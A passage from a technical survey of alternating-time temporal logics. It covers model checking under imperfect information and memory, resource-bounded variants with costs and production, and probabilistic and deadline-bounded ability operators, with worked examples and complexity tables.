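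If we limit the number of memory values to k, model checking is no harder than for memoryless agents, because an algorithm can still guess the whole strategy and check it. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*, assuming that the number of agents is fixed and k is encoded in unary.

If any finite number of memory values is allowed, the problem is undecidable for three or more agents. We could search for a strategy with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on memory values, which would find one if it exists but would otherwise never end.

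Vester's proof, which is a sketch, uses another game about a Turing machine. Players 1 and 2 each wait for a signal. A player who receives it after round j must recite the machine's jth configuration, meaning the contents of the tape together with the machine's state and the position of its head. Player 3 controls the signals and can delay player 2's by one round. The game checks one of three things:

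- If both signals come after the first round, both players must recite the initial configuration.
- If the signals come at the same time, the recitations must be identical.
- If player 2's signal comes one round later, player 2 must recite the configuration that follows player 1's.

Neither player knows which check is under way, so both must be ready to recite the correct configuration after every round. With perfect recall they can always do this. With k memory values, a player can give at most k different recitations, which is enough only if the machine returns to an earlier configuration and then loops. No algorithm can decide whether a machine does this. If the machine never repeats a configuration, players 1 and 2 can win with perfect recall but not with finite memory, so some coalitions need infinite memory.

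### Three ways to make the problem decidable

Both proofs need agents who each see something the other does not, and hidden events that keep creating new uncertainty. Each of the following restrictions removes one of these requirements.

**Communicating coalitions.** Dima and colleagues let the members of a coalition base their actions on everything they have observed between them. A virtual supervisor receives the members' observations and tells each member only what to do, because an agent who learned what the others had seen could use it later in a different coalition. In the game about the tape, a supervisor of agents 1 and 2 would see both kinds of signal and could tell all the positions apart, so the agents would not be forced to copy an action from one play to the next. In general, the supervisor is a single player with partial information, so an algorithm can track the set of states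 that the supervisor considers possible. The algorithm also has to record in which of the possible plays the goal has already come true, because this may happen at different times in different plays.

In a hierarchical system, where agent 1 sees everything that agent 2 sees, agent 2 confuses any two plays that agent 1 confuses. In the game about the tape, agent 2 would then confuse cell 1 with separator 1, separator 1 with cell 2, and so on along the tape, so it would have to do the same thing at every position and could not pass the head to one particular cell. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that carries decidability over from classes of games, such as those with hierarchical observation, to model checking ATL\* for agents with partial information and recall. It also proves decidability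 for hierarchical cases of a richer version of ATL\*, in which agents keep their strategies when the formula turns to another coalition.

Maubert and Murano report that in 2017 Belardinelli and colleagues solved the model-checking problem for broadcast systems, where agents act in public. If a game is deterministic and everyone sees all actions, the initial state and the observed actions together determine everything that has happened. Agents can then be uncertain only about the initial state, and this uncertainty cannot grow as the play goes on. In the game about the tape, agent 3 creates new positions by secretly choosing when to stop the signals. If agents 1 and 2 could see these choices, they would know which position the play represents.

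Each restriction suits different applications. A team with a reliable private channel satisfies the first, and a chain of command in which superiors see everything their subordinates see satisfies the second. An open auction or a card game with open bidding may satisfy the third. Components of a distributed system that act on separate sensors and do not communicate may satisfy none of them.

### Different variants, different laws

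A formula is valid in a variant if it is true at every state of every model. Jamroga and Bulling compared the variants and found that, for ATL, only the two with perfect information have the same valid formulas. They report that researchers had previously disagreed about whether the variants differ in their valid formulas, with some on each side thinking the answer obvious.

Every formula that is valid for partial information is also valid for perfect information, because perfect information is the special case in which each agent can tell all states apart. The converse is false, because the fixpoint law is valid for perfect information but not for partial information.

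More surprisingly, for objective ability, every formula that is valid for memoryless agents is also valid for agents with recall. Any model can be unfolded into a tree whose states are the histories of the original model. A memoryless agent in this tree can do exactly what an agent with recall can do in the original model, so any formula that is satisfiable with recall is also satisfiable without memory.

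Additional laws hold for agents with recall. One is ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F¬p → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩Gp, which means that if p can stay true forever, all the agents together can keep it true. This can fail for agents without memory. Jamroga and Bulling's counterexample is an absent-minded husband whose wife is angry if he does not kiss her in the morning and suspicious if he kisses her twice. He cannot tell whether he has already kissed her, so he either never does it or keeps doing it. There is a play in which he kisses her exactly once, but no memoryless strategy produces it.

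Objective and subjective ability each have laws that the other lacks. With recall, the two implications in the table on "eventually" show this, since one is valid only for objective ability and the other only for subjective ability. For the memoryless case, Jamroga and Bulling use a longer formula. The one question they left open in this comparison is whether every formula valid for memoryless subjective ability remains valid with recall.

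### Satisfiability and axioms

Satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete for ATL with perfect information. For partial information, Niewiadomski, Kacprzak and colleagues (2020), in *MsATL*, report that nobody knew whether it is decidable at all, even though model checking is decidable for the memoryless strategies they study. The usual decision procedures break down "eventually" and "always" with the fixpoint laws, which are no longer available. (Adding fixpoints to the language as operators of their own, as in the epistemic mu-calculus, yields a different logic.)

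The tool MsATL, the first for this problem, searches for a model directly. The user enters a formula, the number of agents, the number of local states of each agent, and the propositions that each agent can observe. One part of the program proposes transitions and truth values step by step, and another calls an existing model checker to test whether the unfinished model could still be extended to satisfy the formula. On eight randomly generated formulas, the search took 12 to 106 seconds with two local states per agent, and about 4 to 58 minutes with five. These formulas could not contain the "next" operator because the model checker for partial information does not support it.

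If MsATL finds a model, the formula is satisfiable, but larger models may still exist when it finds none. Trying ever larger sizes would eventually find a finite model if there is one. With a computable bound on the size of the smallest model, the search could stop there, which would make satisfiability decidable.

Axiom systems are available mainly for coalitions that pool their knowledge. In the logic of Dima and colleagues, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is equivalent to DK_C⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, because the same strategy has to work after every history that the coalition cannot rule out. In 2011, Guelev, Dima and Enea added operators about the past to this logic and proved their axioms complete for a large part of the language. These operators can express that a goal has already come true, even if nobody knows when. In the courier example, a knows after one move that the courier has been at the door.

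### Systems described by a few variables

In the complexity results above, the size of a model is its number of states and transitions. But engineers rarely list the states. They describe a system with variables and rules, and n true-or-false variables may give 2ⁿ states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines how hard model checking is for memoryless agents with partial information when size is measured by the length of this shorter description.

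NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose positive answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. P^NEXP contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a NEXP oracle.

| Logic | List of states | Short description, objective | Short description, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| coalition logic | P if objective; between NP and Δ₂ᴾ if subjective | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
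| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP | P^NEXP |

The results for ATL and ATL* correct a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which placed both problems in NEXP. According to He and colleagues, both halves of the earlier proof fail. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a formula about a single move with objective ability, for which PSPACE is enough, and the proof of membership in NEXP established only a weaker upper bound.

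P^NEXP arises here in much the same way as Δ₂ᴾ does for a list of states. The algorithm again works through the ability operators from the inside out and checks whether suitable strategies exist, but a strategy may now have exponentially many entries. For the lower bound, He et al. encode a problem made up of yes-or-no questions, each of which depends on the earlier answers. Nested ability operators check these answers, and negation is needed when the answer is "no".

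The results for coalition logic show that requiring a coalition to recognize its strategy can greatly increase the number of actions it has to choose. With objective ability, only each member's action at the current state matters. With subjective ability, the joint strategy must work at every state that some member considers possible. If agent a cannot tell exponentially many states apart but agent b can, the coalition has to choose exponentially many actions of b for a single move. This cannot happen to an agent acting alone, because it takes the same action at all the states it cannot tell apart.

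The new results also affect the choice between ATL and ATL*. When complexity is measured in the number of states, model checking is easier for ATL than for ATL* unless Δ₂ᴾ and PSPACE are equal. He and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the model checker MCMAS supports ATL but not ATL* for memoryless agents with partial information. However, when complexity is measured in the size of the short descriptions that such tools actually take as input, model checking is in the same complexity class for both logics. He and colleagues propose to investigate whether this also holds for the input language of MCMAS, and whether the tool could be extended to ATL* efficiently.

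## Costs, budgets and renewable resources

In the logics discussed so far, actions use no resources. But a robot may know how to reach its goal and still lack the battery charge to get there. Resource-bounded logics therefore give each action a cost and each ability operator a budget.

### Actions with costs

A resource is anything that actions use up or supply in whole units, such as money, fuel or battery charge. The models now also include a fixed number r of resources and a cost function, which assigns r integers, one per resource, to each action of each agent at each state. A positive number means the action consumes that many units, and a negative number means it produces them, though some papers use the opposite signs. The cost of a joint action of coalition C is the sum of the costs of its members' actions, excluding what other agents spend. Every agent can also idle at every state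 at no cost.

A budget b consists of one number for each resource, which may be ∞. The two ability operators then become:

- ⟨C^b⟩φ is true at a state if C has a joint action that costs at most b and makes φ true at the next state, whatever the others do.
- ⟨⟨C^b⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if C has a joint strategy such that every resulting play meets the goal ψ, and at every point of the play C's total cost so far is at most b.

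Because the limit applies at every point, C cannot overspend first and earn the difference later. A nested operator brings its own budget. In an example from Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics*, the formula

⟨⟨{a,b}^100⟩⟩ ((⟨{a,b}^0⟩ abort) U (⟨⟨a^0⟩⟩G orbit))

means that a and b can, with at most 100 units of energy, reach a position from which a can stay in orbit at no further cost. Until then, they can always abort the mission for free.

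Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan, Hoang Nga Nguyen and Abdur Rakib introduced resource-bounded coalition logic (RBCL) in 2009 and resource-bounded ATL (RB-ATL) in 2010. In both logics, actions can consume resources but not produce them. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2018) studies RB±ATL, in which actions can do both.

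### One unit of charge and a trip that costs three

A robot a stands at a dock with 1 unit of charge. It has three actions there:

| Action at the dock | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | dock |
| charge | −1 | dock |
| go | 3 | goal |

At the goal, the robot can only idle. Let p be true only at the goal.

Without the charging action, ⟨⟨a^1⟩⟩Fp is false at the dock, because the trip uses 3 units and the robot never has more than 1. Adding the action makes the formula true, because the robot can charge twice to reach 3 units and then make the trip. Even ⟨⟨a^0⟩⟩Fp is then true, since the robot can charge three times.

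Unlike in ATL without costs, the successful strategy needs memory, even though the robot always knows where it is. The robot must charge on its first two moves and set out on the third, all from the same state. A memoryless robot would repeat the same action in that state, so it would either charge forever or set out immediately without enough charge for the trip.

### When resources can only be spent

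If no action produces anything, the law for "eventually" needs only a small change. For a finite budget b,

⟨⟨C^b⟩⟩Fφ is true if and only if φ is true, or b can be split into d + d′ such that ⟨C^d⟩⟨⟨C^{d′}⟩⟩Fφ is true.

C spends up to d on the next move and keeps d′ for the rest of the play. An algorithm can therefore work through the budgets from smallest to largest. For each budget, it runs the usual ATL procedure with the free actions and uses the results for smaller budgets to handle actions that consume resources. At the dock without a charger, the smallest sufficient budget is 3. If the formula has length n, the model has m transitions and budgets are written in unary, this takes time proportional to n^r × m, which is exponential only in r, the number of resources.

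This law fails when actions can produce resources. Suppose that using the charger yields 2 units and takes the robot to a second dock, which has no charger. With 1 unit, the robot can still reach the goal by charging and then spending 3. But from the second dock it needs a budget of 3, which is larger than any part of the original budget of 1.

### The algorithm for RB±ATL

With production, the robot's charge can grow without limit, so an algorithm cannot simply list all combinations of states and amounts. The algorithm of Alechina and colleagues searches forward from the starting state instead. It keeps track of the current state, the resources left and the path so far. For "eventually φ", it treats each point on a path as follows:

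1. If C could not force "eventually φ" from here even with an unlimited budget, the branch fails.
2. If the path has already visited this state with at least as much of every resource, the loop has gained nothing, and the branch fails.
3. If the path has already visited this state with no more of any resource and less of some, the loop is productive. The algorithm sets the resources that have grown to ∞, because C can repeat the loop as often as necessary.
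4. If φ is true here, or every resource is now ∞, the branch succeeds.
5. Otherwise, the algorithm tries each joint action that C can afford. The branch succeeds if, for one of these actions, the search succeeds from every state that may result.

Idling at the dock with 1 unit leads back to the dock with 1 unit, so that branch fails at step 2. Charging instead leads back to the dock with 2 units. Step 3 then sets the charge to ∞, and the branch succeeds at step 4.

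For "always φ", the algorithm treats loops differently. It counts a path as a success if the path returns to a state with at least as much of every resource as before, because C can repeat the loop forever. It counts a loop that loses some resource and gains none as a failure.

The search always ends. Since there are finitely many states, a branch that never ended would visit some state infinitely often. Amounts are natural numbers and cannot keep falling, so we can pick infinitely many of these visits at which the first resource never decreases. From those we can pick infinitely many at which the second resource never decreases either, and so on for all r resources. This is the idea behind Dickson's lemma. For "always", any two of the picked visits end the branch in success. For "eventually", step 3 can set at most r resources to ∞, so after some point it changes nothing. Any two picked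 visits after that point have equal amounts, so step 2 ends the branch.

In a second example from the same paper, a partner reduces the budget an agent needs. Agent a₁ can turn one unit of resource r₂ into two units of r₁, and then needs five units of r₁ to reach the goal. Alone, a₁ needs a budget of three units of r₁ and one of r₂. Agent a₂ can turn one unit of r₁ back into one unit of r₂, which returns the play to the start. Together, they need only one unit of r₂. If a₁ converts four times and a₂ converts back three times, they have exactly five units of r₁.

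Dickson's lemma also implies that, for each goal and state, finitely many minimal budgets determine all the sufficient ones. For the robot at the dock, the only minimal budget is 0 with the charger and 3 without it. In *Parameterised Resource-Bounded ATL*, Alechina, Demri and Logan give an algorithm that computes such budgets from a model, so the user need not guess a budget and test it.

### Why the opponents' costs matter

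*On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* determines how hard model checking for RB±ATL is by translating the problem into one about vector addition systems with states. These are finite machines with counters that can go up and down. A machine cannot take a step that would bring a counter below zero, and it cannot test whether a counter is exactly zero. In the translation, the counters hold C's resources. Each joint action of C changes the counters, and the machine then splits into one copy for each possible reply by the opponents. The replies leave the counters unchanged because the opponents' costs do not count. If both sides could change the counters freely, no algorithm could decide whether one side can force the play into a given state.

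The table also includes a logic with a fixed bound on the total amount of resources in the system. For this logic, *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) proves that an earlier algorithm's exponential running time is unavoidable.

| Logic | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|
| RB-ATL (no production) | polynomial for a fixed number of resources, with budgets in unary |
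| total amount bounded | EXPTIME-complete |
| RB±ATL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| RB±ATL, fixed number of resources | in EXPTIME |
| RB±ATL, one resource | in PSPACE |
| RB±ATL, one agent | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| RB±ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete |

ATL* is already 2EXPTIME-complete without costs, so adding resources does not raise its complexity class. Adding them to ATL raises the complexity from P to 2EXPTIME. The parameterised logic used to extract the budgets is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

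### Small changes that make the problem undecidable

Resource agent logic (RAL), which goes back to work by Bulling and Farwer, gives the user more choices. *The virtues of idleness* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2017) studies a version in which each agent has its own stock of resources. If one member of a coalition spends a unit while another produces one, the spender must already have that unit. In RB±ATL, only the sum of the two amounts counts, so the pair could do this with an empty budget.

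A RAL formula specifies which agents have limited resources and whether a nested operator gives the agents fresh resources or leaves them with what remains. An example from the paper shows that both choices matter. A robot's goal is to reach a position from which it can send data to its base, and then stay there forever by alternately sending and charging. Moving costs 2, sending costs 1 and charging yields 1. The environment can obstruct the robot at a cost of 1, and the robot then has to move twice.

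| Rules | Charge the robot needs at the start |
|---|---|
| only the robot has limited resources, and it continues with what remains | 5 |
| the environment has limited resources too, and starts with none | 3 |
| only the robot has limited resources, and it gets 1 fresh unit on arrival | 4 |

In the first case, the robot may have to spend 4 on moving and needs 1 more to start sending. In the second, the environment does not have enough resources to obstruct the robot.

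These choices also affect decidability. The undecidability proofs use two-counter machines, which are finite programs that can raise, lower and test two counters for zero. Such machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, so no algorithm decides whether they halt. Resources can serve as the counters, and performing an action that consumes one unit shows that a counter is not zero. RB±ATL has no way to show that a counter is zero, but each of the following changes adds one.

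**Limits on the opponents.** Let agent 1 run the program, and let agent 2 hold the same amount of each resource as agent 1. Whenever agent 1 claims that a counter is zero, agent 2 may perform a test that uses one unit and leads to a failure state. Agent 2 has the unit needed for the test only if the claim is false.

**Nested operators that keep the remaining budget.** Here a formula can check claims of zero without an opponent. It is true if an agent can reach the halting state and, at every claim of zero on the way, does *not* have enough left to carry out the test. This uses a negation in front of an ability operator. If such negations are forbidden, the problem is decidable again. The restricted language can still express that two agents can rob a bank, after which one of them can escape using only what is left of the budget.

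**No free idling.** In this version of RAL, only infinite plays count. Suppose the opponent can challenge a claim that the agent has no units left by taking the play to a state where the agent's only action uses one unit. If the agent has no unit, the play ends and is ignored. If it has one, the play continues through a state that marks an error. With free idling, the agent can continue in either case, so the challenge can't distinguish a true claim from a false one.

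If finite plays also count, an agent gains nothing by running out of resources before it reaches its goal. Alechina and colleagues proved that model checking is then decidable even without idling, provided that each nested operator starts with a fresh budget and only C has limited resources. Model checking is also decidable without idling if, as in RB±ATL, C must have enough resources to follow its strategy forever on every play.

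| Limited resources | Nested operators | Free idling | Plays that count | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only C | fresh budget | yes | either | decidable |
| only C | fresh budget | no | finite and infinite | decidable |
| only C | fresh budget | no | only infinite | undecidable |
| opponents too | fresh budget | yes | either | undecidable |
| only C | remaining budget | yes | either | undecidable |
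| only C | remaining budget, no negated abilities | yes | either | decidable |
| only C | remaining budget, no negated abilities | no | only infinite | undecidable |

Undecidability arises even in small systems. With limited opponents, either two agents and two resources or four agents and one resource are enough. With remaining budgets, either one agent and two resources or two agents and one resource are enough.

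### A common pool

When agents hold private stocks, even one resource can make model checking undecidable, because each agent's stock acts as a separate counter. Bulling and Nguyen (2015), in *Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources via Alternating Büchi*, consider agents who all draw on a common pool. All agents have limited resources, and nested operators continue with whatever is left in the pool. Model checking is decidable if only one resource can grow without limit, and undecidable if two or more can. With one such resource, the whole system has a single unbounded counter, which the height of one stack can represent, and the program can store the bounded resources in its states.

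The definition lets the opponents draw on the pool first. In Bulling and Nguyen's example, a department has a travel budget of $4,000 for a dean, two professors and three lecturers. A conference trip costs $2,000, $1,000 or $500, depending on the category. The dean may choose any category, the professors either of the cheaper two, and the lecturers only the cheapest. The lecturers alone cannot ensure that they all go, because if the dean and the professors each spend $1,000, only $1,000 remains and the lecturers need $1,500. The lecturers and professors together can ensure that all the lecturers go, because the professors can stay at home and the dean can spend at most $2,000.

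### Resources that always run down

In many systems, some resource decreases with every action and cannot be replenished, such as time, the charge of a non-rechargeable battery or a satellite's propellant. Alechina and Logan (2018), in *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource*, assume that there is at least one such resource and that every action, including idling, uses at least one unit of it. An agent with k units can therefore make at most k moves, so all plays are finite, even if other resources can grow.

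Suppose the robot at the dock also spends one unit of time on every action. With 1 unit of charge, it can then reach the goal in 3 units of time but not in 2, because it needs two actions to charge and one to make the trip.

Model checking becomes much easier because the algorithm needs no loop tests and stores only one path at a time. If budgets are written in unary, it uses polynomial memory, whereas model checking for RB±ATL in general takes doubly exponential time. The same polynomial bound holds for RAL with a diminishing resource, including the variants that are otherwise undecidable.

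Alechina and Logan prove that the assumption even makes model checking decidable for agents with partial information and perfect recall, a problem that is undecidable in ordinary ATL. A finite model has only finitely many histories of limited length, so an algorithm can try every uniform strategy.

### Which budgeted powers come from a game

To ask which patterns of power a game with costs can have, we need a separate effectivity function for each budget. Let E_b(C) contain a set X if C has a joint action that costs at most b and guarantees a next state in X. Two conditions follow directly:

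- *A larger budget never removes a power.* If b ≤ b′ for every resource, E_{b′}(C) includes E_b(C), because C can still afford the same actions.
- *Disjoint coalitions add their budgets as well as their powers.* If C and D have no common member, X is in E_b(C) and Y is in E_d(D), then X∩Y is in E_{b+d}(C∪D). The two coalitions carry out both joint actions, at a total cost of at most b+d.

Free idling means that every coalition can force the set of all states with a budget of 0. By the second condition, a coalition that gains members can therefore still do everything it could do before on the same budget.

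The maximality axiom for the grand coalition, ¬⟨∅^b⟩¬φ → ⟨N^b⟩φ, is not valid. When the robot is at the dock with a budget of 1, the goal is a possible next state, so the empty coalition cannot force the robot to stay away from it. But the robot, which is the only agent, cannot force {goal}, because the trip costs 3. However, for every reachable state t, all the agents together can force {t} with *some* finite budget.

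For single moves, we can also prove a converse. The following conditions on the functions E_b at a state, together with the two above, are necessary and sufficient for them to come from a game with costs and free idling:

- Every E_b satisfies liveness, safety, outcome monotonicity and the crown condition.
- E_b(∅) is the same for every b and has a smallest member T.
- For every t in T, the set {t} is in E_b(N) for some finite b.

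To prove sufficiency, we add payments to the game in which players name coalitions and sets. Each player names a coalition containing them, a set X and a price b, and pays an amount that may be 0. A coalition C forms if its members agree on C, X and b, if X is in E_b(C), and if their payments cover b. Let p be the total of all payments. The next state t must lie in T and in the set X named by each coalition that forms, and {t} must be in E_p(N). As before, the players' numbers and picking rules select one of the allowed states. The condition on adding budgets and the crown condition guarantee that at least one state is allowed.

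If X is in E_b(C), the members of C can force X by naming it and paying b. Conversely, suppose that C leaves out at least one player, pays at most b and forces Y. The sets named by the coalitions formed inside C restrict the result to some set Z in E_b(C). Outsiders' payments do not count towards C's costs, so an outsider can pay enough to make any state in Z allowed and then pick that state. Y must therefore include Z, so Y is in E_b(C). If C is the grand coalition, the rule about E_p(N) ensures that it cannot force any result at a lower cost than E allows.

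All these conditions also hold in games where actions produce resources, but no action in the game just constructed produces any. One-move powers are therefore never enough to determine whether production is possible. For example, removing the charging action from the dock leaves all one-move powers unchanged, because idling also leads back to the dock, but it makes ⟨⟨a^1⟩⟩Fp false. One-move powers determine a coalition's long-run powers in ATL but not in RB±ATL, so a representation theorem for long-run powers in RB±ATL would also have to account for the resources each move produces.

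Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Rakib gave complete axiom systems for RBCL and RB-ATL in the papers that introduced them. Neither system covers actions that produce resources. RB±ATL allows such actions, but the law that splits a budget between the next move and the rest of the play fails there, so an axiom system for RB±ATL would need to treat "eventually" differently.

### Paying for information instead of actions

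Budgets can also limit what agents find out. In *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026), the formula F_aφ means that evidence for φ is available given the resource a. This resource could be the time needed to watch the first n digits of a stream, or the distance a robot travels to explore a map. How resources combine depends on their type. The robot adds up the lengths of its paths, but someone who needs both the first three and the first five digits of a stream only has to watch for five units of time. The logic therefore allows any algebra with suitable operations for using two resources together and for choosing between them. Majer and colleagues prove strong completeness, which means that their axioms derive everything that follows from any set of premises, even an infinite one. Unlike RB±ATL, which tracks the resources used to change the state while other agents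 may interfere, this logic tracks the resources needed to learn about the state and has no operator for what a coalition can force. Neither logic covers a robot that must divide one battery between looking for the goal and travelling to it.

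## Chance, deadlines and degrees of success

A coalition that cannot guarantee its goal may still have a good chance of reaching it, and one that can guarantee it may take too long. Four quantities make statements of ability finer:

| Quantity | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| probability | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_d Fφ | C can make φ true eventually with probability at least d. |
| time | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F_{≤k} φ | C can make φ true within k units of time. |
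| payoff | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F(v_a > k) | C can raise agent a's total payoff above k. |
| information | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F H_a^{≥m}{φ, ψ} | C can bring about a state where a has at least m bits of uncertainty about φ and ψ. |

### Probability of success

In probabilistic ATL (PATL), a combination of actions gives each possible next state a probability, and agents may choose their actions at random. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, use this truth condition:

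The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_d ψ is true at state s if and only if coalition C has a joint strategy such that, for every joint strategy of the other agents, ψ holds with probability at least d.

In matching pennies, player 1 cannot force a match. But suppose player 1 lays heads with probability x. The coins then match with probability x if player 2 lays heads, and 1−x if player 2 lays tails. The smaller of these numbers is largest when x is 1/2, so player 1 can secure a match with probability 1/2 and no more. Player 2 can likewise secure a mismatch with probability 1/2. These two guaranteed probabilities sum to 1, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the same holds in every one-move game between two players with finitely many actions.

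It can fail for larger coalitions, because the members randomize independently. Suppose a, b and c each choose 0 or 1, and a and b win if they agree with each other but not with c. If a and b could share one coin toss, they would win with probability 1/2. With separate tosses, they can secure a probability of only 1/4. But c cannot hold them below 1/2, because if c is more likely to choose one number, a and b can both choose the other.

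Over many moves, an agent that chooses at random can be almost certain to reach a goal it cannot force. In the three-state model for ATL, the play moves from s0 to s1 if a and b choose the same number, and otherwise to s2, from which a can return. Agent a cannot force "eventually s1" from s0. But if a chooses at random and always returns, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and n attempts all fail with probability 1/2ⁿ. So a reaches s1 with probability 1, even though a play that never reaches it is possible.

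PATL is also more expressive than ordinary ATL because it can distinguish a fair coin from a biased one. In ATL, the truth of a formula depends only on which next states have positive probability. With the empty coalition, PATL's operator describes chances that no agent's choice can lower. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) points out that Probabilistic CTL\*, an older logic without coalitions, is the part of PATL\* that uses only the empty coalition.

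### Which probabilistic powers come from a game

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and let v_C(X) be the highest probability with which C can secure a next state in X. Superadditivity takes a weaker form here. If C and D have no common member,

v_{C∪D}(X∩Y) ≥ v_C(X) + v_D(Y) − 1.

When both coalitions carry out their strategies, the outcome falls outside X with probability at most 1−v_C(X) and outside Y with probability at most 1−v_D(Y), so it lies in both with probability at least v_C(X) + v_D(Y) − 1. In matching pennies, the players can guarantee "match" and "mismatch" respectively with probability 1/2 each, so the bound is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, as expected, because the pennies cannot both match and mismatch.

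Maximality becomes v_N(X) = 1 − v_∅(S∖X). These two conditions are necessary, as is the condition that values never decrease when the set or the coalition grows, but together they are not sufficient. Suppose there are three possible results, and every coalition, including the empty one, has the value 1/2 for each set of one or two results. All the conditions hold, but each of the three mutually exclusive results would have a probability of at least 1/2 whatever anyone did, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

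A representation theorem therefore needs a condition that involves more than two sets at a time. For a single agent a, the right condition is that, for every set X, some probability distribution assigns X probability exactly v_a(X) and assigns no set Y a probability greater than v_a(Y). These distributions can serve as the agent's actions. For several agents, the question appears to be open.

### Probability of avoiding failure

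Naumov and Ros (2019), in *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games*, found no completeness results in earlier work on probabilistic versions of ATL. They axiomatize a different kind of probability. Some states in their models are failures, and [C]_p φ is true at a state if C has a joint action such that, whatever the others do,

- the next state is not a failure, with probability at least p; and
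- φ is true at every non-failure state that may come next.

In one example, car a is overtaking car b when a truck comes towards them. If a accelerates and b slows down, a passes safely with probability 0.9, so the two cars together can secure a safe pass with that probability. If a accelerates and b keeps its speed, the probability is 0.6, and if b accelerates too, it is 0. Car a alone therefore cannot guarantee any positive probability of passing safely.

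The second condition makes this operator stricter than PATL's. If an action leads to φ with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a safe state where φ is false, it secures φ with probability 0.9 in PATL but does not make [C]_{0.9} φ true.

There are three axioms besides the laws of propositional logic:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [C]_p(φ→ψ) → ([D]_q φ → [C∪D]_{max(p,q)} ψ), for C and D with no common member | Separate coalitions can combine their powers and keep the better guarantee of survival. |
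| [C]_p φ → [C]_q φ, if q ≤ p | A guarantee of survival includes every weaker one. |
| ¬[C]_p ⊥, if p > 0 | No coalition can survive into a contradiction. |

The first axiom uses the maximum because each guarantee of survival holds whatever the other coalition does. One rule lets us infer ψ from φ and φ→ψ, and another lets us infer [C]_0 φ from a proof of φ.

Naumov and Ros prove that this system is complete for single formulas, and decidable if the thresholds are rational numbers. They also prove that, as with ATL, no sound system with finite proofs is complete for infinite sets of premises. For example, if the game is guaranteed to survive with probability at least 0.9, at least 0.99, at least 0.999 and so on, then it survives with probability 1. But a finite proof can use only finitely many of these premises, and those are also true in some game with a tiny chance of failure.

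They state that this obstacle disappears if formulas cannot mention the empty coalition, since a nonempty coalition may need a different action for each threshold. But a similar obstacle remains at threshold 0. The premises ¬[N]_{1/n} ⊤ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on together mean that every joint action is certain to fail. Then [N]_0 ⊥ is true, because there are no non-failure states at which ⊥ would have to hold. But any finite set of these premises is also true in a game with a small positive probability of not failing, where [N]_0 ⊥ is false. The strong completeness theorem for the smaller language is therefore incorrect as stated.

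Its proof divides the probability of survival among several next states and assumes that each share is positive, even when the total is 0. The proof for single formulas contains the same step but is easy to repair, because only finitely many thresholds matter there and the model can use a positive probability below all the positive thresholds.

### Checking systems with uncertain probabilities

Model checking for PATL is undecidable when agents have partial information and unlimited memory. Berthon and colleagues report that it is decidable for memoryless strategies and extend this result to strategies with bounded memory. They also allow for errors in the model's probabilities, which often come from data.

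In one example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water is at normal quality, it will reach high quality in the next step with probability 1 if both companies treat their wastewater, and with probability 0.5 if only one does. Each company alone can therefore guarantee high quality with probability at least 0.5. If every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, this guarantee falls to 0.45, while the two together can still guarantee 0.95. When coalitions use deterministic strategies with bounded memory, deciding whether a formula remains true under all such errors is in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that an NP algorithm can solve with an NP oracle.

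The lowest possible chance of success can depend on whether errors in the probabilities are linked. In a variant of the example, one company's treatment raises the quality from normal to high with probability 0.5+x and keeps it high with probability 0.75−x, where x lies between 0 and 0.25. The chance of high quality after two steps is at least (0.5+x)(0.75−x), which never falls below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the product could be as low as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

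PATL compares probabilities only with fixed numbers, so it cannot directly express that one strategy is at least as good as every other. Strategy logics are better suited because they have variables for strategies. In 2019 Naumov and Ros knew of no probabilistic version, but Berthon and colleagues now list one. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) presents a logic that also compares the probabilities of several independent runs. It can express optimality and the existence of Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Its games are turn-based, so it does not cover matching pennies directly. Model checking is undecidable in general but decidable when strategies have bounded memory.

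### Deadlines

If every move takes one unit of time and agents know the current state, deadlines make formulas shorter but don't let them express anything new. For example, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F_{≤2} φ is equivalent to φ ∨ ⟨C⟩(φ ∨ ⟨C⟩φ). The saving can be exponential, because a deadline of k takes about log k binary digits to write, whereas a formula of coalition logic needs k nested operators to describe what happens k moves ahead. With partial information the equivalence fails, for the same reason that the fixpoint law for "eventually" fails.

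*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses an operator with both a probability threshold and a step limit. In the three-state model, a can attempt a match on moves 1, 3 and 5, so it can reach s1 from s0 within five moves with probability 1 − 1/8 = 7/8. Such formulas do not unfold as simply, because the chance of success may differ between next states, and only the average has to reach the threshold.

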